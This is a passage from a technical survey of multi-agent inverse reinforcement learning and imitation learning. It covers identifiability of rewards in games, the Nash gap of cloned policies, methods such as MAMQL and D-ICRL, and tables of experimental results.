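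The experiments show the difference between explaining behaviour and recovering the reward. In one set of simulations, one player had four actions, the other had six, and there were two features. The weights were identifiable, and the errors in the weights and payoffs fell at about the predicted rate as the number of rounds rose from 1,000 to 1,000,000. In another set, with six actions each and six features, the weights were not identifiable, even though there were ten equations for six unknowns. The payoff error persisted with more data, but the equilibrium computed from the estimated payoffs still converged to the true one.

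A simulated Markov game with four states, five actions each and six steps gave these average errors:

| Sample size | Error in the reward | Error in the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

Ten times as much data cut the equilibrium error by 66 percent, close to the 68 percent expected from a square-root rate. It cut the reward error by only 41 percent, and most of that reduction came early. Liao and colleagues regard the equilibrium error as the more important measure because it tests whether the inferred reward accounts for what the players did. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict the same players in the same game, but the measure is little help in predicting what they would do in a different game.

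### Do the players play the equilibrium?

All of these inferences assume that the observed behaviour is a particular kind of equilibrium, and the answer can change completely with the kind. For example, if hunter 2 always hunts stag, while hunter 1 does so 999 times in 1,000 and hunts hare once, the value we infer for $u$, hunter 1's advantage from hunting stag, depends on which kind of equilibrium we assume.

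| What the learner assumes | What it infers |
|---|---|
| Exact Nash equilibrium | $u=0$ |
| Nash equilibrium to within 0.01 | $u$ is between about $-0.01$ and 10 |
| Quantal response with precision 1 | $u\approx 6.9$ |

In an exact equilibrium, a player randomises only between equally good actions, so a single deliberate hare hunt means that hunter 1 is indifferent. Had hunter 1 never hunted hare, the learner would have inferred only $u\ge 0$. Barbara and colleagues base their first impossibility result on this difference. A learner can't distinguish an action with probability zero from one with a small enough positive probability, yet the two cases have very different feasible sets. In some games, therefore, no finite number of observations is enough to estimate the feasible set.

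The problem becomes solvable if each action a player uses has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1 percent, the learner needs about 300 rounds to be 95 percent sure of having seen a given action. It then needs a further number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to estimate the probabilities accurately enough to locate the set to within $\epsilon$.

The impossibility also disappears if the learner allows for approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than some tolerance $\alpha$ by deviating. But Barbara and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow as $\alpha$ shrinks, and the learner has to choose $\alpha$. If hunter 1 hunted hare once in 100 rounds instead of once in 1,000, a tolerance of 0.01 would give $u\le 1$, which excludes the true value of 3.

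Under quantal response, the learner can infer payoffs from how often agents make mistakes. This is very informative if mistakes become exponentially rarer as the payoff lost increases. But if hunter 1 went after the hare because of fog, the figure of 6.9 does not measure his payoffs. The learner must also know the precision $\beta$, since doubling it and halving every payoff leaves the behaviour unchanged.

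The experiments described here can't settle which assumption is right for real agents. Freihaut and Ramponi trained their experts with an algorithm designed to find Nash equilibria, while Liao and colleagues drew their data from the equilibrium their method assumes and gave the method the correct precision. Liao and colleagues hope to apply the method to firms that set prices by algorithm, and they cite research in which such algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit agreement. A zero-sum model seems to me a poor fit for that case, because two firms that keep prices high both profit at their customers' expense, and no zero-sum payoff matrix between the firms can represent a shared gain.

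One option is to assume less about the players. Barbara and colleagues mention work by Nekipelov and others that estimates what bidders in advertising auctions are willing to pay. It assumes only that each bidder learns from experience to do about as well, over time, as the best fixed strategy would have done in hindsight. The bidders need not have reached an equilibrium.

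## Recovering each agent's reward when interests conflict

The first multi-agent methods mostly left out conflict. Natarajan and colleagues (2010) inferred rewards for several agents under a central controller, so no agent in their model had to anticipate another. Reddy and colleagues (2012) assumed a Nash equilibrium among agents who respond to one another, but did not let one agent's reward depend on another's actions. This restriction excludes even the Stag Hunt.

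Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, review this work and Lin's earlier method for zero-sum games, then address two-player games in which interests may partly coincide. They give a separate algorithm for each of five assumptions about how the players behave. The players may maximise their combined reward, play the Nash equilibrium with the highest combined reward, or play the best correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal can coordinate them. The other two cases are special Nash equilibria, one cooperative and one roughly win-or-lose. The observer has to know which case applies, because the observer can't infer it from the players' actions.

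### A reward inside a classifier

These methods need small games with known transition probabilities. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted one that works in large games with unknown transitions, and they began with a new model of fallible players, the *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium*. It imagines the players revising their actions in turn. Each player looks at what the others are currently doing and picks an action with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $\lambda$ is the precision. After many rounds the frequencies of the joint actions settle down, and those frequencies are the equilibrium. (In a game with several steps, the value of the action replaces $r$.)

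In the two-hunter example with $\lambda=1$, a hunter picks stag 95 percent of the time when the partner is hunting stag, and hare 73 percent of the time when the partner is hunting hare. In the long run, both hunt stag 81 percent of the time, both hunt hare 11 percent, and they hunt different animals the remaining 8 percent. In a quantal response equilibrium with the same precision, the hunters choose independently, each hunts stag 94 percent of the time, and both hunt hare less than 1 percent of the time. The new model has the advantage of always giving unique long-run frequencies, but it predicts quite different data from the same payoffs.

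These frequencies generally have no usable formula, so Yu and colleagues instead maximise a *pseudolikelihood*, which is the product of each agent's probability of acting as it did, given what the others did. With enough data, this gives the same answer as maximising the full likelihood.

They do the fitting with two networks per agent. One is a policy $q$ that generates behaviour. The other is a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability that an action came from the expert and not from $q$. Its output has the form

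$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+q(a\mid s)}.$$

If the expert takes the action with probability $\pi_E(a\mid s)$, and both visit the state equally often, the best possible estimate is $\pi_E/(\pi_E+q)$. Training therefore pushes $f$ towards $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. By the soft Bellman equations that logarithm is $Q-V$, which equals $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$ when the next state is certain. Yu and colleagues build $f$ in the same shape,

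$$f=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

so that $h$ can take up the value function and leave the reward in $g$. Nothing forces the split to come out this way, since $g$ can absorb some potential shaping too.

An earlier method, multi-agent generative adversarial imitation learning (MA-GAIL), uses an ordinary classifier. Once the policy imitates the experts perfectly, the classifier outputs 0.5 for everything, so no reward can be recovered from it. The discriminator of Yu and colleagues also ends up outputting 0.5, but $f$ can still be recovered because the formula keeps $q$ separate.

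Both methods learned from 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. In a task where three agents must reach three landmarks, the new method scored −47.5 and MA-GAIL −52.8, while the experts scored −43.2 and random play −391.3. In a competitive task where one agent heads for a target and another tries to keep it away, the new method's rewards had an average linear correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for MA-GAIL. A correlation of 0.69 still leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

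### Averaging over the other agents

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja et al., 2025) presents MAMQL, a method that does not use a discriminator. MAMQL learns one value function per agent and derives both the agent's policy and its reward from that function.

Agent $i$'s full value function $Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$ depends on everybody's actions. With four cars and three actions each, it has 81 values in every state. The agent can't see the others' choices in advance, though, so its own decision depends only on the average

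$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big],$$

which has three values. MAMQL learns this average directly. The policy follows from it as $\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\propto e^{\lambda\bar Q_i(s,a_i)}$, and if $\lambda=1$ the value of a state is the softened maximum $V_i(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\bar Q_i(s,a)}$. With the other agents' policies held fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so the soft Bellman equation gives its average reward:

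$$\bar R_i(s,a_i)=\bar Q_i(s,a_i)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V_i(s')\mid s,a_i\big].$$

(Haynam and colleagues credit this model of the players to Yu and colleagues, but it is the quantal response equilibrium, in which players respond to each other's average behaviour and not to each other's current action.)

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The agents play with their current policies, and the learner stores what happens.
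2. For each agent, the learner adjusts $\bar Q_i$ to reduce
$$\mathbb E_{\text{own play}}\big[V_i(s)-\gamma V_i(s')\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\big[\phi(\bar R_i(s,a_i))\big],\qquad \phi(x)=x-\tfrac{x^2}{4}.$$
3. A separate network $R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$ learns a reward for each joint action, so that its average over the others' actions matches $\bar R_i$.

The second step comes from IQ-Learn, a single-agent method by Garg and colleagues. The expert term raises the inferred reward of the actions the expert took, while the other term lowers values in general. The function $\phi$ peaks at 2, so the learner gains nothing by raising a reward above 2. Computing the expected next value exactly would require the outcomes of all 27 combinations of the other three cars' actions. MAMQL instead uses the one next state that occurred, which gives a biased estimate but takes much less computation.

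The third step has the same limit as in the Stag Hunt, which is that behaviour reveals only average rewards. Suppose a car at a junction earns 0 for waiting, 2 for going while the other car waits, and −4 for going when the other car goes too. If the other car waits 90 percent of the time, going is worth $0.9\times 2-0.1\times 4=1.4$ on average, and with $\lambda=1$ the car goes 80 percent of the time. A car that earns 1.4 for going whatever the other does would behave identically, even though its reward gives it no reason to avoid a crash. Choosing between the two rewards requires a further preference, which MAMQL supplies by adding a regularisation term to the reward network. A term that favoured small rewards would give about 1.54 for going alone and 0.17 for crashing, which turns the crash penalty into a small bonus.

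Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three simulated environments:

- In Gems, two agents on a grid collect gems of their own colour for 1 point each. Purple gems are worth six times as much, but only if both agents stand on purple gems at the same moment.
- In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup, and both earn 10 for each delivery.
- In a four-car version of Highway-Env, each car earns 2 for getting through an intersection and −4 for colliding.

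The baselines were behaviour cloning, IQ-Learn applied to each agent separately, a version of IQ-Learn whose value function takes everyone's actions as input, and the adversarial method of Yu and colleagues. These are the average returns over 1,000 test episodes:

| Method | Gems (agent 1 / agent 2) | Overcooked | Highway-Env |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 / 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 / 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
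| IQ-Learn, joint actions | 11.45 / 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn, separate | 8.65 / 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4.55 / 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Adversarial method | 2.04 / 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL nearly matched the expert in two environments and reached a little over half of the expert's score in Overcooked. It also converged faster, taking 13,000, 4,000 and 10,000 episodes in the three environments, compared with 45,000, 31,000 and 43,000 for the joint version of IQ-Learn and 100,000 in each for the adversarial method. When Haynam and colleagues reduced the number of demonstrations, MAMQL's returns fell more slowly than the baselines'.

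The adversarial method scored surprisingly poorly, below cloning in both Gems and Highway-Env. The comparison may understate what the method can do, because Yu and colleagues started its training from a cloned policy, and Haynam and colleagues don't describe doing the same.

MAMQL's predicted rewards had a mean squared error 3 to 300 times smaller than the baselines'. This is the most direct evidence that the method finds the agents' objectives. But Haynam and colleagues measured this error along trajectories from training, where crashes presumably become rare as the cars learn to drive, so a wrong reward for crashing would barely affect the average. They didn't test the recovered rewards in a changed environment. The experts were trained programs rather than people, a limitation that Haynam and colleagues acknowledge.

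### A perfect copy that fails

The returns in the table assume that every agent sticks to its learned policy. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, ask what happens if one of them doesn't. Their learner is a mediator, such as a navigation app, that recommends an action to every agent. The *value gap* is how much any agent loses, compared with the expert's recommendations, if everyone obeys. Tang and colleagues propose judging the learner instead by how much an agent could gain by disobeying alone. If the agents choose their actions independently, this is the Nash gap, also known as the *exploitability* of the policies. (Tang and colleagues call it regret, a word with a different meaning in online learning.)

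In one constructed game, two players have three actions each and always receive the same reward. A perfect copy has a value gap of zero in this game but is still exploitable.

- In the starting state, the expert recommends action 1 to both. This leads to a lower road, where every state pays 0.
- If player 1 chooses action 2 instead, the players land in a side state. From there, action 2 by player 1 and action 1 by player 2 lead to an upper road that pays 1 per step until near the end of the game.
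- In the side state, the expert recommends action 3 to both, so player 1 can't reach the upper road alone.

Players who follow the recommendations never reach the side state, so the demonstrations contain no data on it. The copy agrees with the expert everywhere on the lower road, and in the side state it happens to recommend action 1 to both players. When both players obey, the copy matches the expert's frequency of every state and action, so it has the same value as the expert under any reward function. But under the copy, player 1 can choose action 2 twice and collect $H-2$ in a game of $H$ steps, or 48 in a game of 50, while the same deviation earns nothing under the expert.

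A short decomposition shows where the problem lies. Player 1's gain from deviating against the copy is the sum of

- the gain from the same deviation against the expert, which is at most zero at an equilibrium,
- the value gap, which is zero for a perfect copy, and
- the difference between what the deviation earns against the copy and what it earns against the expert.

The last term depends on how the other players would respond in states reached only when a player deviates. With a single agent, there are no other players to respond, and Tang and colleagues prove that the two ways of judging the learner then coincide.

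The reward in this game is shared, so Player 2 also profits from the deviation, and the "loss" is a failure to reproduce an equilibrium. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives a zero-sum version. For any learner that has only recordings, it constructs a game in which the expected Nash gap is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma=0.9$, however many recordings the learner has. Knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help in this version. It would have helped in Tang and colleagues' game, because the learner could have steered the players back to the road seen in the recordings.

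Inferring a reward doesn't automatically solve the problem either. In single-agent problems, a learner that simulates the environment during training avoids the compounding of small errors that weakens cloning. Tang and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears when they measure exploitability, where their multi-agent version of inverse reinforcement learning gets the same guarantee as cloning. A learner with the true reward could work out what to do in the side state, but the demonstrations provide as little information about the payoffs there as about the actions.

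### When a copy is safe

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that if the expert visits every state, matching the frequency of every state and action reproduces the equilibrium exactly. It also shows that matching only the state frequencies is not enough, because different actions with different rewards can lead to the same state visits.

Freihaut and colleagues replace the demanding requirement of full coverage with a *concentrability coefficient*. For each state, it compares how often a player who deviates to exploit the copy would visit with how often the experts did in the recordings. If the deviating player would visit some state 20 times as often as the experts did, the coefficient is at least 20. If the experts never visited that state, the coefficient is infinite. The researchers' bound on cloning's Nash gap is proportional to this coefficient and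 inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings.

This left open whether it is enough for the recordings to cover the states that a sensible deviation against the *experts* would reach. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-state counterexample in which this coverage is not enough. In the first state, player 2 chooses between a quiet state with zero reward and a contest that player 1 wins on average, so at equilibrium player 2 always chooses the quiet state.

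Suppose the contest is a form of matching pennies. Player 1 wins 19 if both coins show heads and 3 if both show tails, and loses 5 if they differ. Player 1 can show heads a quarter of the time and win 1 on average whatever player 2 does. But the contest never appears in the recordings, and a cloning algorithm that has no data for a state chooses each action with equal probability. Player 2 can then enter the contest, always show tails and win 1 on average against the copy. Freihaut and colleagues call this an irrational deviation, since it would lose against the real expert.

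So the recordings have to cover every state that a best response to *any* policy might reach. Let $C_{\max}$ be the concentrability coefficient for this larger set. The paper proves that, in the worst case, every learner without access to the expert needs at least on the order of $C_{\max}/\epsilon^2$ samples to bring the Nash gap down to $\epsilon$. Cloning needs on the order of $C_{\max}^2/\epsilon^2$, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the game. No offline algorithm can therefore improve on cloning's dependence on $\epsilon$, and if $C_{\max}$ is infinite, none can succeed in every game.

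Some games are more forgiving. Bergerault and colleagues consider experts with *dominant strategies*, which are best whatever the others do, as hunting stag was in the easy hunt. For $n$ players and a cloning error of $\epsilon_{\text{BC}}$, the Nash gap is then at most

$$\frac{2n\,\epsilon_{\text{BC}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The error here is the total difference in action probabilities, averaged over the states the experts visit. With two players and $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 0.00025 guarantees a Nash gap of at most 0.1. In other games the bound has an extra term for how far a player's best response can jump when the others' policies change slightly. Entropy regularisation tends to smooth out these jumps, which is a reason to expect copies of somewhat random experts to be safer.

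Generalisation can also help, because an unseen state may resemble a familiar one, whereas the impossibility results treat it as a complete unknown. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, tested this on a three-by-three grid where two agents race to a corner. Cloning with a separate entry for every state and action fitted the demonstrations perfectly but remained exploitable, as did cloning with hand-made features for the agents' relative positions. With features from a linear neural network, the Nash gap fell to zero. They also prove a version of the cloning bound in which the recordings need only cover the relevant directions in feature space, but finding features that achieve this is difficult.

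### Asking the expert

The alternative is to ask the expert what it would do in states it never visits. Tang and colleagues gave the first such algorithm for this problem. It queries the expert along the paths that every possible deviation produces. The number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states, so the algorithm is practical only for tiny games.

Later algorithms search for the important states. MURMAIL, from *Learning Equilibria from Data*, trains an opponent to steer the game towards states where the copy and the expert disagree most, and queries the expert there. Its query bound is on the order of $\epsilon^{-8}$, so halving the permitted Nash gap $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 256. MAIL-WARM, from *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, first trains one player to reach each state at each time step while the other follows the expert's policy. It then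 uses these trained players to visit the states, and records and clones the expert's actions there. This lowers the bound to the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$, the best possible rate, so halving the gap multiplies the bound by only four.

The rest of the bound still grows with the seventh power of the game's length and the cubes of the numbers of states and actions. For ten steps, ten states, five actions and a Nash gap of 0.1, it comes to about 125 trillion queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are worst-case guarantees, and practical versions can use far fewer queries.

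Viano and colleagues built a neural-network version of the querying method and tested it on two board games, using perfect solvers as the experts. In Tic-Tac-Toe it reduced the Nash gap, while plain cloning did not. Connect4 is too large to calculate the gap exactly, so they counted wins as the first player, who can always force a win with perfect play. Against the solver with the least added noise, the querying method won 32 percent of games and cloning won none. Against the solver with the most noise, they won 97 and 54 percent. Against an opponent trained to exploit the learned policy, the querying method won 21 percent and cloning won none.

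## Several observers learn a team's shared constraints

Some groups of agents have no conflict of interest. Suppose the two drones belong to one company, share an aim and obey the same bans. Four people watch them on different days, so each has recordings of only some flights. They can't share the recordings, perhaps because these show who was in the room. *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) presents an algorithm, D-ICRL, that lets such observers jointly estimate the team's rewards, constraints and policy. It builds on two methods for a single expert whose reward the learner already knows.

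### Forbidding one cell at a time

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the older form of maximum entropy IRL, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward $R(\tau)$. A set of constraints $C$ removes some trajectories and leaves the rest in proportion. The probability of $N$ demonstrations is then

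$$P(\mathcal D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{j=1}^N e^{R(\tau_j)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau\text{ allowed by }C}e^{R(\tau)},$$

provided that no demonstration breaks a constraint in $C$. If one does, the probability is zero. Since the learner knows the reward, it can raise the likelihood only by making $Z(C)$ smaller. That means forbidding trajectories that the expert would probably have taken if nothing had stopped it.

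In the drone's room, a reward of $-1$ per step with no other penalty predicts a detour 29 percent of the time, so five detours in a row have a probability of about 0.002. If the learner forbids the air above the person, only the detour remains, and the probability rises to 1, about 500 times higher. Forbidding a remote corner that 1 percent of the predicted flights would touch raises the probability of the five flights by only 5 percent.

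Forbidding something that the expert never did can't lower the likelihood, so the best-fitting set of constraints forbids everything outside the demonstrations. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry consider only simple bans, each on one state, one action or one feature, and add them greedily:

1. Compute the share of predicted trajectories that would touch each candidate under the current constraints.
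2. Discard every candidate that a demonstration touches.
3. Forbid the remaining candidate with the largest share.
4. Repeat until the predicted trajectories stop moving noticeably closer to the observed ones, as judged by a threshold that the user sets.

Finding the best combination of bans is NP-hard, but two rounds of greedy choices rule out at least 75 percent of the probability that the best two bans would have ruled out. This guarantee falls towards 63 percent as the number of rounds grows.

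The method can infer a constraint that doesn't exist, called a *false* constraint, or fail to infer one that does, called a *missed* constraint. Scobee and Sastry tested it on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and the agent would rarely have made that move anyway. The method inferred more false constraints when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions fitted the data closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false.

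They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first fitted a reward to people crossing the same floor without the obstacle, then held it fixed while inferring the constraints. This is a sensible way to separate preferences from constraints, since no obstacle affected the walks used to fit the reward. The method found the middle of the obstacle but missed some of its cells and marked three free cells as blocked.

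### From cells to a classifier

Checking every candidate separately is impossible when positions and speeds are continuous. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of bans with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose output is near 1 for permitted state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

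$$\nabla_\theta\ell=\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that does best under the current constraints. This is again observed minus expected. It raises $\zeta_\theta$ where the expert goes and lowers it where the current policy goes, and the two effects cancel where both go equally often. A penalty on low values of $\zeta_\theta$ discourages unnecessary bans. Because recomputing the policy is slow, the method reuses old trajectories for several updates, reweighting each step by the ratio of the new $\zeta$ to the old one. It stops when the old and new policies have drifted too far apart.

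Anwar and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which can run backwards more easily than forwards. The experts were not allowed to go more than three units behind the origin. The learned agents performed as well as the experts, and so did agents trained with a rival method adapted from adversarial imitation learning.

Both methods reproduced the original behaviour in Ant, but their results differed when Anwar and colleagues transferred the learned constraints to two other robots. One was an Ant with two disabled legs, and the other was a simple point robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Both reached expert level with the new method's constraints. With the rival method's constraints, they never crossed the line, but they earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint, apparently because the rival's constraints ruled out far too much.

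### A team and its observers

D-ICRL drops the assumption that the learner knows the reward. It also allows several experts and several learners. The experts play a constrained Markov game in which they maximise the sum of their rewards, subject to a hard constraint on the sum of their costs:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=0,\qquad r=\sum_i r_i,\quad c=\sum_i c_i.$$

Each $r_i$ and $c_i$ is a weighted sum of features that the learners choose in advance. A cost feature might equal 1 when drone 2 is in a certain cell, or when the drones are within a metre of each other. With a budget of zero, any positive weight on a cost feature imposes the same ban, so the learners can keep the cost weights between 0 and 1 and still express the same constraints.

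Every learner knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the budget, and holds its own batch of complete trajectories. The learners' batches come from different flights, and each trajectory records the states and actions of the whole team. The learners exchange parameter estimates and gradients, but not trajectories. There is no central server whose failure would stop all the learners.

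Cooperation makes the problem much easier than those in the previous section, because the model treats the team as if a single controller moved all the drones. The learner doesn't have to infer which of several equilibria the experts chose. In the Stag Hunt, the combined payoff is 6 for hunting stag together, 2 for hunting hare together and 0 otherwise. A maximum entropy team with these payoffs hunts stag together 98 percent of the time. If the real hunters had settled on hare because neither trusted the other, a learner using this model would wrongly infer that they valued two hares more than a stag.

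### Rewards inside, constraints outside

D-ICRL has an outer problem that estimates the constraints and an inner problem that estimates the rewards and the policy. (The 2023 algorithm for streaming demonstrations reverses this order.)

The inner problem takes the current cost weights $\omega_c$ as given. It is maximum causal entropy IRL with one more condition, which is that the policy must also match the experts' cost:

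$$\max_\pi\; H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mu_i(\pi)=\hat\mu_i\ \text{for every expert } i,\qquad J_{\omega_c}(\pi)=\hat b_{\omega_c}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the vector of feature expectations for expert $i$'s reward, $\hat\mu_i$ is its average in the demonstrations, and $\hat b_{\omega_c}$ is the cost that the experts incur under the current guess. The conditions require matching this cost, rather than the true budget of zero, so that the experts' policy always satisfies them. If the conditions required zero cost, an early guess might forbid a corner that the experts cross on every flight, and then no policy could both match their features and stay out of the corner.

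Each matching condition has a multiplier. The multipliers on the reward features are the estimated reward weights $\omega_r$, and the condition on cost has a multiplier $\lambda$. As Liu and colleagues set out in their survey, the resulting policy is

$$\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\omega_r\cdot\phi_r-\lambda\,\omega_c\cdot\phi_c\big)\Big]+H(\pi).$$

This is the soft Bellman policy with a penalty on cost, so during fitting the hard constraint acts as a large penalty. A soft policy gives every action some probability, so no finite $\lambda$ reduces the cost of a reachable forbidden cell to zero.

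The outer problem chooses the cost weights that make the demonstrated actions most likely under that policy. Its gradient is

$$\lambda\Big(m\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi_c\Big]-\sum_{\text{demonstrations}}\sum_t\gamma^t\phi_c\Big),$$

where $m$ is the number of demonstrations. If the current policy enters a cell more often than the experts do, the cell's cost weight goes up. (The paper prints the difference in the opposite order and without $\lambda$. The order here is the one that penalises cells the experts avoid.)

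Changing the cost weights also changes the best reward weights, and in most bi-level problems the gradient needs an extra term to account for this. That term vanishes here because the inner problem is equivalent to maximising the same likelihood over $\omega_r$ and $\lambda$, apart from sampling error in the transitions. At the inner solution, a small change in the reward weights has no first-order effect on the outer objective. In practice the learners stop solving the inner problem early, so the gradient is approximate, but Liu and Zhu prove that the error disappears as the number of inner steps grows.

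### Agreeing without pooling the data

In the inner problem, each learner repeatedly averages its estimate with those of its neighbours and then takes a step based on its own demonstrations. If $\eta_v$ collects learner $v$'s reward weights and multiplier, the update is

$$\eta_v(k+1)=\sum_{v'}W_{vv'}(k)\,\eta_{v'}(k)-\alpha_k\,m_v\nabla G_v(\eta_v(k)),$$

where $m_v$ is the number of trajectories that learner $v$ holds, and $\nabla G_v$ is expected minus observed features, computed from those trajectories. This is *consensus averaging*. The averaging weights $W_{vv'}$ add up to 1 both for each receiver and for each sender, so the averaging step brings the estimates closer together without moving their overall mean.

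The factor $m_v$ gives every trajectory the same influence. Suppose four learners hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 flights, and see detours in 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of them. The rate over all the flights is 80 percent, but a simple average of the four rates would be 75 percent. Weighting by $m_v$ leads the group towards 80 percent, although no learner sees more than 40 of the flights. The learners don't all have to be in contact at every step, as long as information can travel from any learner to any other within some fixed number of steps.

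The outer problem is not convex, and Liu and Zhu use a more careful method for it, *gradient tracking*. Each learner keeps a running estimate $y_v$ of the group's average gradient and updates it by

$$y_v(n)=\sum_{v'}\bar W_{vv'}\,y_{v'}(n-1)+g_v(n)-g_v(n-1),$$

where $g_v(n)$ is the learner's own gradient at round $n$ and $\bar W$ holds the averaging weights for the outer loop. For example, suppose that two learners begin with gradients of 4 and 0. Averaging gives each an estimate of 2. If the first learner's gradient has meanwhile fallen to 3, it subtracts 1, so the estimates become 1 and 2. Their mean is 1.5, which is exactly the mean of the current gradients, 3 and 0. This holds at every round, and further averaging pulls the individual estimates towards the mean. Each learner then moves its cost weights part of the way in the direction of its estimate, keeps them between 0 and 1, and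 averages them with everyone else's.

A learner reveals some information about its trajectories even if it never shares them. The first value of $y_v$ it sends is its own gradient, which is the gap between the policy's cost features and those in its demonstrations. The recipients can compute the policy's cost features themselves, at least approximately. If they also know how many trajectories the sender holds, they can estimate how often those trajectories triggered each cost feature. In the example of the four watchers, this might reveal how often the drones flew near a particular desk.

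### A slow guarantee

Liu and Zhu prove that after $K$ inner steps, each learner's estimate is within

$$\frac{C_1}{\log K}+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt{\log K}}$$

of the inner problem's solution, for some constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. The second term dominates when $K$ is large. To halve it, $\log K$ must become four times larger, so $K$ must rise to its fourth power. Going from 100 steps to half the error takes 100 million steps, and halving the error again takes $10^{32}$.

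The bound is so weak partly because the step sizes shrink as $1/(k+1)$, so the first million of them add up to only about 14 times the initial step. The inner objective is also strictly convex but not strongly convex. The surface around its single lowest point may therefore be almost flat, and the gradients there are little help in finding it. Since this is an upper bound, the algorithm may not always be this slow.

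In the outer problem, the learners' cost weights converge to exact agreement. But their distance from a stationary point is only guaranteed to fall to the order of $1/\sqrt{\log K}$, however many outer rounds they run, because stopping the inner problem early introduces error into every round. Distance here means the largest first-order improvement in the likelihood available within the permitted weights. Even a stationary point may not be the best solution, because the problem is non-convex.

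### Three experts on a grid

Liu and Zhu reused Scobee and Sastry's nine-by-nine grid but put three experts on it. Each expert heads for its own goal while avoiding obstacles and the other two experts. It can stay still or move to any of eight neighbouring cells, and every action fails 20 percent of the time. With 81 positions and nine actions per expert, there are $81^3\times 9^3$ combinations of state and joint action, or about 387 million. Four learners held 10, 20, 30 and 40 of the 100 demonstrations.

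Liu and Zhu compared D-ICRL with a single learner that had all 100 demonstrations, and with two versions of the greedy method that had the same demonstrations plus the true reward. The table shows false constraints as a share of those inferred and missed constraints as a share of those that exist.

| | Return | False constraints | Missed constraints | Violation rate | Reward distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
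| Experts | 2,003 | – | – | 0% | 0 |
| D-ICRL, four learners | 1,873 to 1,891 | 0% | 18% | 1.0 to 2.0% | 0.75 |
| Same method, one learner | 1,885 | 0% | 18% | 1.3% | 0.73 |
| Greedy, causal entropy | 1,777 | 9% | 12% | 5.7% | Reward given |
| Greedy, trajectory entropy | 1,162 | 18% | 24% | 1.0% | Reward given |
| No constraints | 19 | – | – | 100% | Reward given |

The four learners averaged about 1,880, or 94 percent of the experts' return, and inferred the same constraints as each other. Their results nearly matched those of the single learner with all the data, so distributing the demonstrations made little difference. The constraints mattered a great deal in this environment, since agents with the true reward but no constraints collided and earned almost nothing.

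The two greedy versions differ only in how they treat chance. The version based on whole trajectories models the experts as if they could control whether a move fails, and its return was about a third lower than that of the version based on causal entropy. The causal version missed 12 percent of the constraints, compared with 18 percent for D-ICRL, but 9 percent of the constraints it inferred were false. D-ICRL had a higher return than both versions, although the causal version's returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 300.

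Several of the constraints that D-ICRL missed ban actions the experts would rarely have taken anyway. Missing them does no harm while the experts keep the same goals. But a new expert with a goal in the opposite direction might have reason to take those actions, and the learned constraints would not forbid them.

### Why the behaviour matched and the reward did not

The reward distance in the table is $\lVert\omega_r-\omega_E\rVert/\lVert\omega_E\rVert$, where $\omega_E$ contains the experts' true reward weights. Guessing zero for every weight gives a distance of 1, so 0.75 is not much better. The learned policy still earned 94 percent of the experts' return.

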